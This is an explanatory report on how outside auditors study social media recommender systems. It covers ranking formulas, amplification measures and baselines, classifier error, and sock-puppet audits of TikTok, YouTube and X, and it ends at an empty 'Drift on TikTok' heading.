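# Auditing recommender systems from outside: can it show that they optimize against users' interests?

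## What would it mean for a recommender to work against its users, and what can an outsider see?

A recommender system (or recommender) is software that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, X and TikTok, choose the next video on YouTube, and suggest songs, films, news stories and products elsewhere. Unlike a search engine, a recommender doesn't need a query. Platforms adopted recommenders because people post far more than anyone can read. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's report that by 2016, before it began to rank posts, users missed 70% of what was in their feeds.

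Most critics object to what feeds are sorted for, not to sorting itself. The *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), which STRIPED, a public-health programme at Harvard, wrote for judges, describes feeds as "product designs built to maximize time and advertising revenue". In a 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen (the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal documents) and Damon McCoy argue more bluntly that feeds are "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second".

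The charge that a recommender works against its users combines three claims. The first is that its feed differs from some baseline, such as the same posts in reverse order of time. The second is that the feed departs from what users want, or from what is good for them. The third is that the ranking objective, the quantity the recommender maximizes, causes that departure. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a study that proves a difference from a baseline does not establish the other two.

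### How a feed is made

Edelson and colleagues compared Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube and found that all five gather candidate items, rank them, and assemble them into a feed. X (2026) published a more detailed description of these stages with the code for its "For You" feed, last updated in May 2026.

X's candidates come from two places. One component holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts for those whose numerical representation lies close to the user's own. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. Next, a neural network adapted from the Grok language model takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for every remaining post, the probability of fifteen separate actions. Most of these are friendly or at least neutral,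 such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering on the post. Four express displeasure: choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The recommender multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Weights are positive for actions like reposting and negative for actions like muting. X's description gives these signs but not the values, though some of Facebook's past weights have leaked. The following example therefore applies invented weights to two posts: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for muting the author.

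| Post | Like | Reply | Mute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photograph | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.001 × −20 = −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Jeer at a politician | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 | 0.01 × −20 = −0.20 | 0.25 |

The photograph ranks slightly higher. Raising the weight on replies to 15 puts the jeer ahead, 0.45 to 0.33, even though users' behavior and the predictions haven't changed.

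Other steps besides scoring also determine what appears in the feed. X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, selects the highest-scoring posts, and removes spam and gore. A separate module inserts advertisements. Other companies intervene more directly. Leaked TikTok documents, which Edelson and colleagues quote, describe a "heating" feature that staff use to push chosen videos into feeds until they reach a certain number of views. A video may therefore appear on a user's screen because of the ranking, the candidate search, a diversity rule, an employee or an advertiser.

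A platform has more than one recommender. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, count at least six YouTube features that recommend content in some form, including the homepage, search, autoplay and Shorts, each with its own development team and objectives. An audit of autoplay alone therefore doesn't cover the rest of YouTube's recommendations.

### Four layers of "the objective"

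People who argue about a platform's objective are often talking about different things.

The top-level goals are the company's, such as revenue, users who keep coming back, and sometimes a civic aim. These goals are shaped by how the company sells advertising. Edelson and colleagues write that YouTube and TikTok typically charge per view, so they benefit from long sessions, while Facebook and X more commonly charge for clicks or purchases, so they benefit from active use. According to Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, platforms that maximize viewing time tend to recommend milder material because people break off intense experiences sooner. The link between feed and revenue is also less direct than it may seem, because even ad-funded services often use separate recommenders, with different objectives, for content and for advertisements,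 as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

Software can't use a goal such as revenue to choose a post for one person at one moment, because nobody can trace how that choice affects next year's accounts. Narayanan explains that platforms therefore use engagement signals, which are available immediately for every post.

Companies translate their goals into metrics, which they use to decide which software changes to launch. Engineers run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version, and compare that group with everyone else on measures such as how many people open the app on a given day. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to demote posts of the kind that users in surveys had called "bad for the world". Narayanan reports that the first version suppressed objectionable content but also led people to open the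 app less often, so the company released a weaker version. Someone who read only the scoring formula could not tell why Facebook had made that choice.

The weights are the ranking objective in the strict sense, and at Facebook people set them by hand. The probabilities come from the trained model, and nobody writes down what it has learned. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that Black viewers were seeing film thumbnails featuring minor Black characters, and the company replied that it does not ask for anyone's race. Narayanan says the two accounts are compatible, since a model that personalizes by viewing history can reconstruct something close to race without being instructed to. The feed then treats people in a way that no goal, launch metric or weight specifies.

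### What users want, and what is good for them

The second claim, that feeds depart from users' interests, depends on how those interests are defined. Platforms mostly infer them from behaviour, largely because they have so much data on it. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because there were orders of magnitude more viewing records.

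Stated preference, meaning what users say they want when asked or what they set through a control, can look quite different. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people configured feeds around values they chose, and reports that the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their existing engagement feeds. Zero correlation means that the engagement ranking ignores the chosen values. Only a negative correlation would show that the ranking runs against them.

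People don't always say in the moment what they would say after thinking it over, so a user's considered judgement is a separate standard, and it is harder to measure. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users did not notice even large effects of controls that worked.

Wellbeing can conflict with all of these. Stray and colleagues give the example of a person with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. They leave open whether the platform may, or must, override the request if it can infer the disorder and research shows that such videos do harm. An auditor can't leave this open as easily, because a feed that shows the videos would pass a test of stated preference and fail a test of wellbeing.

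### Why behaviour misleads: chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that behaviour can be a consistently misleading sign of what people want, not just a noisy one, in which case more data would not fix the problem. In their example, a party host sees an empty bowl and refills it. This would have been fine if the bowl had held salad, but it held potato chips, and the guest who emptied it was hoping that somebody would take it away.

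Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. The reflective self, "system 2", gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it still wants more with probability q; otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self, "system 1", finds the next item irresistible with probability p, in which case the user continues without deliberating. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

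A session thus has two phases. Until the reflective self is done, the user consumes 1/(1−q) items on average, each with a net gain of v − W. After that the user stays for as long as item after item hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1−p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

When the utility would be negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these figures:

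| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A platform can double its average session from five items to ten in a way that doubles users' utility or in a way that reduces it to zero, and session length alone doesn't distinguish the two. In the second case, making the content any more moreish would cause the user to quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. In the more realistic case where moreish items are also more enjoyable, engagement and utility can rise together for a while, but utility then falls and is again zero when engagement peaks.

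The platform in the model wants its users to be happy but cannot observe whether they are, so this can happen without greed. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder feeds by past behaviour would make the same mistake. The model also suggests that retention is a weak safeguard, because users leave only when a visit makes them worse off. A feed could therefore pass a launch test that counts daily visitors even if it had removed nearly all of the benefit to users.

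This is theory, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It assumes that users can forecast what a visit will be worth and that items come independently from an unchanging pool. It also defines the user's interests as those of the reflective self. Someone who considers an evening of idle scrolling a good evening may disagree with that definition.

### Misalignment, error and harm to others

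A ranking objective is misaligned if pursuing it gives users results that are systematically worse, by their own considered judgement or for their wellbeing, than those of some other ranking the platform could have used. An objective can meet this definition even if the platform intends no harm.

The clearest case on record is SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents across the United States used. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how employees noticed that agents tended to take the first flight on the screen, and how the company arranged the display to favour its own flights. The top flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. When Congress asked, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that this preferential display was the whole competitive point of building the system.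 In 1984 regulators required operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, with the weight of each, to anyone who asked. Investigators of SABRE had evidence of a skewed display, passengers who were worse off for it, and an owner who admitted the purpose. Auditors of social media seldom have such an admission.

Many unwelcome recommendations are prediction errors rather than the result of a misaligned objective. According to Narayanan's 2023 figures, people engage with less than 1% of the posts a recommender shows them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Better prediction reduces these errors, but if the objective is misaligned, it delivers more of the wrong thing. An outsider may be unable to tell the two problems apart from what appears on the screen. In the worked example above, the jeer also reaches 0.45 if the weight on replies stays at 10 and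 the network wrongly predicts a 6% chance of a reply instead of 4%. This is one reason why outputs alone do not reveal weights.

A recommender may show a user a boring video on purpose. Recommenders show unfamiliar material to learn how a user responds to it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), internal TikTok documents that Der Spiegel revealed in 2021 also describe holding back some videos that would have interested users because the frustration made the app more addictive.

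A recommender can harm third parties without working against its users. Google once placed its own health service first in results for health-related searches. Sandvig and colleagues remark that a worried patient might have been just as happy with that page as with the Mayo Clinic's, and the losers were Google's competitors. Election misinformation is a harder case, since the people who consume it may love it while it harms everyone else. An A/B test cannot detect that harm, because the control group lives in the same democracy and is harmed too. Such harms may well be worse than a user's wasted evening, but finding more toxic or more partisan posts in a feed is not by itself evidence that the recommender works against the person reading it.

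### Degrees of access

Outsiders usually have black-box access, meaning they can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but not its code, data or model. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that a feed's input includes a user's attributes and entire history on the platform, and that earlier recommendations shaped that history. So no one can try every possible history or run exactly the same test twice.

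Sandvig and colleagues sorted outside methods into five types of audit. They took the word "audit" from field experiments in which researchers sent employers matched résumés under different names. The table lists these types along with the kinds of access that researchers now use or seek.

| What the investigator can reach | Methods | Type in Sandvig and colleagues | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
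| Pages that automated requests can fetch | Scraping | Scraping audit | Most personal feeds |
| What real users saw and did | Surveys; data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of their platform data or a record of what they saw | Noninvasive user audit | What caused it |
| Feeds under conditions the researcher controls | Sock puppets, which are accounts that researchers run; experiments on volunteers | Sock puppet audit; crowdsourced audit | Weights, model, launch metrics |
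| Non-public platform data | Formal data requests | None | Whatever the request does not cover |
| Code or internal documents | Published code, leaks, court disclosure | Code audit | Often the live data and the full trained model |
| The running system | Company studies, joint studies, regulators' inspections | None | Depends on the terms |

The rows are not ranked from least to most revealing. Published code can reveal the form of the scoring formula but nothing about any particular person's feed, while donated data can reveal what is in a particular person's feed but not the form of the formula.

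Each of the 2014 types has a weakness. Surveys suffer from bad memory and embarrassment, and Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% when researchers compare what people report with what they did. Software that records the screen avoids much of this, but cause is still hard to establish because real users differ in many ways at once and aren't randomly assigned to conditions. Scraping has the same problem. Sock puppets solve it because the researcher can vary one trait and hold the rest fixed. They can also explore subjects that people won't discuss with a stranger, such as HIV status, but they feed the platform false data. A crowdsourced audit replaces the program with human testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, largely because American computer-crime law seemed to them to threaten automated accounts more than paid people doing the same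 clicking.

They were pessimistic about auditing code. Companies guard it as a trade secret, and publishing it helps spammers. It may also not explain much. When Reddit released part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did, and some resorted to running data through it to see what came out.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the systemic risks their recommenders pose. Article 40 of the act lets researchers vetted by regulators obtain the platforms' non-public data.

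Regulators can go further and inspect the system itself, although the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) found little agreement on what an inspection should examine or how. Only the companies have unlimited access to their software and know who all their users are. Jonathan Stray told AlgorithmWatch that even with full access, it was unclear how an audit would work or what it would report. A Facebook employee once admitted that the company itself did not know how a change to its news feed would turn out.

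## What does an audit measure, and compared with what?

An audit usually counts how often some kind of post appears in a feed and compares that count with another feed's. If the count is higher, critics say that the platform "amplifies" such posts. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani found that people use the word in three ways. It can mean that a post reached more people than it would have under a different design, only that the platform showed it, or that users saw it without asking for it. Audits mostly use the first meaning, so the auditor has to specify the different design. The feed that this design would produce is the baseline feed.

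Given a baseline, there are two simple ways to express the difference:

amplification ratio = (share in algorithmic feed / share in baseline feed − 1) × 100%

algorithmic lift = share in algorithmic feed − share in baseline feed, in percentage points

The following invented figures show how far the two can diverge.

| Content and baseline | Algorithmic feed | Baseline feed | Ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
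| Political posts, chronological baseline | 30% | 20% | +50% | +10 points |
| Toxic posts, chronological baseline | 1.5% | 1.0% | +50% | +0.5 points |
| Political posts, popularity baseline | 30% | 35% | −14% | −5 points |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but someone who reads 200 posts sees 20 extra political posts and one extra toxic post. The third row has the same algorithmic feed as the first but a different baseline. Depending on the baseline, an auditor could truthfully report that this platform amplifies politics or that it suppresses politics.

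Morosini and colleagues used both the ratio and the lift in their study of X. They used the lift for day-by-day analysis because many accounts had days with no toxic posts in their chronological feed, which made a daily ratio impossible to calculate. The overall ratio was higher for toxic posts than for political ones (39% against 14%), but political posts gained more space in the feed because they were far more common to begin with.

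### Choosing a baseline

Audits of Twitter, now X, have mostly used a reverse-chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows as the baseline. This suits a platform where following is central. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless, and on Facebook an auditor would have to decide whether to include posts from a user's groups.

A chronological timeline is not a neutral baseline, because it favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) found that news outlets were much more dominant in chronological timelines than in Twitter's engagement-based ones. A drop in news under the algorithm may therefore partly reflect how often newsrooms post.

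The baseline also depends on which account is used to measure it. *Auditing the audits* simulated a Twitter-like platform, using data from volunteers to predict which tweets 6,363 French accounts would like or retweet. The median age of tweets in the chronological feed was 2.8 hours for accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, but 47 minutes for accounts that followed a realistic number. In the engagement-ranked feed, the median age hardly changed (4.8 and 4.5 hours). A sock puppet that follows a few dozen accounts therefore has an unusual chronological baseline.

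Earlier recommendations influence whom people follow, so a chronological feed can carry over a recommender's past bias. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), simulated 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. Their recommender showed each account the posts closest to its interests, but gave some accounts an undeserved boost. Each account had a 5% chance of following any account it saw. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared the recommender with a chronological feed and measured no amplification, however large the boost. The favoured accounts had already gained extra followers, so the chronological feed favoured them just as much. Had the earlier rounds been fair, a large boost would have shown up as about four times the baseline exposure. The simulation shows that a finding of no amplification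 is weak evidence of a fair recommender, but it doesn't indicate how large this error is on a real platform, where people don't follow accounts at random.

Platforms can also change the baseline. X now ranks even its "Following" feed with Grok by default and offers chronological order as an option, as NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches Following Feed on X* reported. An auditor who uses that feed as a baseline without switching it to chronological order is comparing one ranked feed with another.

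European law provides another possible baseline. Article 38 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling". Auditors can use this version as a non-personalized comparison even where chronological order makes little sense. But the article doesn't prescribe how platforms must order the items, so the option may differ greatly between services. The audits that the DSA requires may not establish what the option does. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of those audit reports, found that auditors verified users' control over recommenders in varying ways, and that the reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions.

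Popularity-ranked and random feeds are easy to define, but comparing personalized feeds with them can make personalization look benign. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested several recommenders on two collections of items with content warnings, such as for blood and gore. It compared the share of such items among 100 recommendations with their share in the user's own history. Popularity ranking increased the share most in one collection and random selection did in the other, while the personalized recommenders that did best reduced it. Personalization benefits people who avoid gore when it uses their history to recommend less of it. Random feeds are more useful for detecting personalization than for judging it. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used one to help validate a method for separating videos that TikTok had matched to a user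 from videos it showed to explore the user's tastes.

Comparing recommendations with users' own choices comes closest to testing whether a recommender works against its users. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) counts a topic as amplified if the people who systematically consume it get little value from it. That value is known in a simulation, but not with real users. An auditor who infers it from past clicks makes the mistake of assuming that people value whatever they click on, and one who asks users directly, as Milli and colleagues did, needs their cooperation.

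*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) recommends comparing more than two algorithms, since no baseline is neutral. If a recommender shows more political posts than each of the chronological, popularity and random feeds, we learn more about it than we would from any one of those comparisons.

### Twitter's own experiment

The amplification ratio comes from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), a study from inside the company. When Twitter began to rank its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological version. By 2020 this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár and colleagues compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

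Their ratio used reach, the number of people who encountered at least one tweet from a given set, instead of shares of the feed. An encounter meant that half the tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. After adjustment for the sizes of the two groups, a ratio of 0% means that users of the two timelines were equally likely to encounter a tweet from the set, and 100% means that users of the ranked timeline were twice as likely.

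The team analysed tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that engagement ranking favours extremes.

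When Huszár and colleagues calculated the ratio for each politician separately, however, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap, so one party can gain more than another even if ranking increases every politician's reach equally. Suppose that each of four politicians reaches 100 people in the chronological timeline and 150 in the ranked one, an individual ratio of +50%. The two in party A reach the same 100 people chronologically but entirely different people under ranking, so their combined reach rises from 100 to 300, or +200%. The two in party B have separate audiences in both timelines, so their combined reach rises from 200 to 300, or +50%.

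Reach also doesn't count repeat views. In the simulation in *Auditing the audits*, 10% fewer far-left users saw any tweet from legislators of the far-left party LFI under engagement ranking, but far-left users saw those tweets 34% more times in total. The same feed therefore suppressed or amplified the party, depending on the measure.

Across all users in the simulation, engagement ranking again favoured right-wing legislators. But when *Auditing the audits* divided users by their politics, the ranking mostly favoured legislators who agreed with the user. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from communist legislators and 31% fewer from the centrist LREM. However, they also saw more from some far-right legislators, who shared their hostility to elites. The simulation didn't reproduce Twitter's software, so it can't overturn the company's results. But it suggests that a national average can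 look like a political preference in the algorithm when the algorithm is responding to what different users like.

Random assignment makes the Twitter study unusually strong evidence that the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one. However, people in the control group still saw posts that users of the ranked timeline had retweeted, and Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small. They did not identify the mechanism behind the gap between parties, but suggest that the parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain it.

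### Ranking or a different pool of posts?

Algorithmic and chronological feeds also draw on different pools of posts. Twitter's ranked timeline in 2020, like X's "For You" feed today, included tweets from outside the user's network, such as those a followed account had liked. The chronological timeline had only tweets and retweets by followed accounts.

This difference alone can produce a large ratio. Suppose 20% of posts from followed accounts and 40% of posts from everyone else are political, and a feed takes half its posts from each source without regard to politics. Political posts then make up 30% of the feed, which is the same +50% as in the first example. An auditor who attributed the increase to the scoring formula would be wrong. Morosini and colleagues therefore describe their ratio as the total change in exposure from switching feeds, not the effect of ranking. Isolating that effect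 requires two orderings of the same pool of posts, which outsiders can rarely get from a live platform.

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray and colleagues want a measure that holds users' behaviour constant, because a new algorithm changes what people click, whom they follow and what they post. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt. A two-week comparison may therefore miss the effects of a lasting change of feed, or pick up effects that fade.

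### Drift, diversity and exposure

Some audits compare a feed with its own past. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 sock puppet accounts to measure three kinds of drift: from unrelated videos to ones that match the account's interests, between a polarizing topic and a neutral one (cooking), and between opposing sides of a polarizing topic.

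In one part of the study, 32 accounts first watched and liked 25 videos about a single polarizing topic. For the next 15 days, they liked both cooking videos and videos that took their assigned side of the topic. The eight accounts assigned to US politics received 5,117 political videos, and politics and cooking kept stable shares of their feeds. Flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, vaccine accounts 126 and climate accounts only 6, as cooking videos came to dominate their feeds. Cooking is very popular on TikTok, which could explain some of this. Popularity can't easily explain the difference between vaccines and US politics, since hashtags for both were used some 20 to 30 million times.

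Drift can be low in a feed that was lopsided from the start. Four further accounts liked both sides of US politics equally, but their feeds began at about −0.7 and ended at −0.8 on a scale from −1 (only left-leaning videos) to +1 (only right-leaning videos). Pecher and colleagues caution that political events in January 2026 may have contributed to this lean to the left.

Diversity measures describe how a feed distributes attention. The Gini coefficient, for example, is 0 if every followed account appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few accounts fill nearly all of the feed. A concentrated feed may be too narrow, or its user may mainly want to hear from close friends.

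Lum and Lazovich propose dropping the baseline for plainly harmful material and counting how many people see it. This avoids the problem of a biased follow network, but it doesn't show what the recommender contributed, since a user may have followed the source deliberately.

### Who decides what counts as toxic or political?

Auditors use software to label posts because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. Morosini and colleagues classed a tweet as toxic if Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored it above 0.5. For political content, they used a language model, which they checked against 200 tweets labelled by hand.

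Small error rates matter a lot when the content is rare. In the earlier example, toxic posts made up 1.5% of the algorithmic feed and 1.0% of the baseline. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag 3.17% of the algorithmic feed and 2.78% of the baseline, and the relative difference falls from 50% to 14%, because most of the flagged posts in both feeds are harmless. Errors can also create a difference where none exists. If a classifier mistakes heated but civil political arguments for abuse, a feed with more politics will seem more toxic.

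Test scores give only a rough idea of these errors. The language model in the TikTok study identified topics with 95% to 98% accuracy and sides with 90% to 100%. But Pecher and colleagues collected the test videos through TikTok's search, and they acknowledge that they may have left out less straightforward ones.

An audit's result can depend on categories that are themselves in dispute. Huszár and colleagues also studied links to American news outlets, using political ratings from two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. For the same tweets and algorithm, strongly left-wing outlets gained more from Twitter's ranking than centrist ones under AllSides' ratings, but gained the least under those of Ad Fontes, which tends to rate left-leaning publications as more neutral.

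Audits that depend on a company's classifier also risk losing it. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has been the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service ends after 31 December 2026. Researchers who repeat a Perspective-based audit in 2027 will need another classifier, and may struggle to tell a change in the feed from an effect of the new classifier.

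### From exposure to harm

Even with perfect labels and a sensible baseline, a ratio of +50% for political posts may arise because the user enjoys politics, and a feed with a ratio of zero can still be harmful. For example, someone with an eating disorder who follows accounts that post dieting videos may see equally many of those videos in both feeds. Measures of drift have the same limitation. TikTok's feed moved away from the vaccine videos that some of Pecher and colleagues' accounts had liked. This departs from those accounts' apparent preferences, but many people would call it an improvement for the accounts assigned to the anti-vaccine side.

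Evidence about harm has to come from users. In the published version of their study, Milli and colleagues asked readers to judge tweets from Twitter's engagement-based and chronological timelines and report how each tweet made them feel. Tweets from the engagement-based timeline made readers angrier than those from the chronological one, by 0.27 standard deviations, and also happier, by 0.12.

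## What have scripted sock puppets found?

A sock puppet lets auditors control an account's history, but it can't feel angry or happy, so it can't supply the kind of evidence that Milli and colleagues collected from readers.

### From an invented user to a finding

In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) tested whether TikTok shows left-leaning and right-leaning users different comments under the same video. They created 25 accounts: ten to train as left-leaning, ten to train as right-leaning, and five to leave without any history. For training, they chose five TikTok channels per side and matched them by type and, roughly, by audience size, pairing Kamala Harris's channel with Donald Trump's and CNN's with Fox News's, for example. Without this matching, a difference between the groups might come from the popularity of what they had watched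 instead of its politics.

In a pilot, passively watching partisan videos did not make the accounts' recommendations noticeably political. Searching for a channel by name and then watching ten of its videos worked much better. For training, each partisan account made five such searches and watched 50 videos a day for three days.

Next, Yan and Wu checked that TikTok had learned each account's intended leaning. An auditor who skips this step may compare accounts that the platform treats as the same. Yan and Wu requested each account's recommendations without playing them, since playing them would have trained the account further. They then labelled about 60 videos per account by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of these videos were political and its own side's videos outnumbered the other side's. Seventeen of the 20 passed, four of them after extra training. The nine successful left-leaning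 accounts received 45% left-leaning videos and 5% right-leaning ones, while the eight successful right-leaning accounts received 41% right-leaning videos and 6% left-leaning ones. Dropping the three failures makes sense for this question, but it limits the results to users whose politics TikTok has recognized.

The 17 accounts and the five untrained controls then opened 65 election videos from centrist channels and recorded the first 50 comments on each, in order. Comparing these lists of comments is harder than it sounds.

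### Identical twins and random variation

Two accounts with the same instructions still get different recommendations, because recommenders try out items to learn how users respond, platforms run A/B tests, and new posts arrive all the time. Researchers measure this variation with twin accounts, which have the same history and do the same things at the same time. A difference between user types can be attributed to user type only if it exceeds the difference between twins.

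Two TikTok accounts that behave identically can get very different feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two American accounts that watched every video in the same way, and compared the videos' hashtags. They counted two videos that share 2 out of 10 hashtags as 20% similar. The two accounts' feeds were only 10% similar on average, while videos within a single account's feed were about 20% similar to one another. If one account had been left-wing and the other right-wing, an auditor might have mistaken that gap for political personalization. The amount of noise is also uncertain, because the same paper's analysis of location reports similarities of 25% to 38% for American control accounts.

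Yan and Wu trained several accounts of each type, so any two accounts in the same group served as twins. For each video they ranked the pairs of accounts from the most similar comment lists to the least similar, and calculated:

R = (mean rank of between-group pairs − mean rank of within-group pairs) / (N(N − 1)/4)

N is the number of accounts. R is 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group, and close to 0 if the grouping makes no difference. The data were shuffled 1,000 times to see how often chance produces an R as large as the observed one.

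This test needs at least four accounts per group to reach the usual 5% threshold, however many videos each account watches, and more if effects are small or feeds are noisy. For example, two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts form six pairs. If the two within-group pairs are the most similar, their mean rank is 1.5 and that of the other four is 4.5, so R = (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1, a perfect separation. But four accounts can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the labels would match that split one time in three even if politics made no difference. With three accounts per group, the chance is one in ten, and with four it is one in 35.

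There is no general rule for how many crawls an audit should run for each setting. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, ran at least eight synchronized crawls for each setting they tested, partly so that a YouTube A/B test affecting one crawl wouldn't determine the result. Repeating the audit months later instead tests whether the finding lasts.

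In Yan and Wu's TikTok audit, all groups of accounts saw nearly the same comments, but not always in the same order. When they compared the order, they found an R above 0.25 for more than a quarter of the videos. Fourteen videos showed strong personalization, but only five had enough left- and right-leaning comments to test whether TikTok favoured the account's own side. On some of the five, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, while left-leaning comments showed no consistent pattern. The study has no evidence of which order users would prefer, so it bears only on the composition of what they see.

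### Politics on YouTube and X

In an influential earlier audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) examined whether YouTube radicalizes its viewers. They trained automated browsers on videos of one political ideology, then recorded the homepage recommendations and followed the trail of "up next" videos from a starting video. According to Chandio and colleagues, the audit found that both features pushed users towards increasingly biased and radical content. This finding concerns the mix of videos recommended, and the trail represents a viewer who accepts every recommendation.

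*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) ran 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning accounts, 30 right-leaning ones, 30 a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. The first three groups followed only media outlets, politicians and political organizations. This kept other interests from affecting the comparison, although real users also follow friends and athletes.

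Yan and Wu report that in this audit both left-leaning and right-leaning users saw mostly content from their own side. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a later study of Twitter, adds that right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure outside the follow network. Accounts that followed nobody also saw a feed skewed to the right. These accounts had expressed no preference, so the skew can't show that the platform went against one. Like the YouTube audit, the study describes what was in the feed.

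*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections. The researchers started each of 20 accounts from a single Senate candidate and let its follow network grow. Each account served as its own control, collecting the first 50 tweets of its algorithmic feed and of its chronological feed twice a day. Twitter's restrictions left gaps in the data for two accounts, so the analysis covers 18.

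On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the algorithmic feed moved the average author 0.12 to the right. Following right-leaning accounts instead of left-leaning ones had a much larger effect, moving the average by 1.54.

Counts of unreliable links can be misleading. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw a link to an unreliable site in 92.5% of chronological sessions but only 27% of algorithmic ones. However, the algorithmic feed showed them far fewer links of any kind (270 against 2,394), and about the same share were unreliable (29% against 32%). The share of sessions with at least one tweet related to a false or unsupported election rumour was twice as high in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one (28% against 14%). This is closer to a measure of users' interests than partisan skew is, because few people want to be misinformed. But it only measures exposure, and sock puppets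 can't show whether anyone believed the rumours.

### Drift on TikTok

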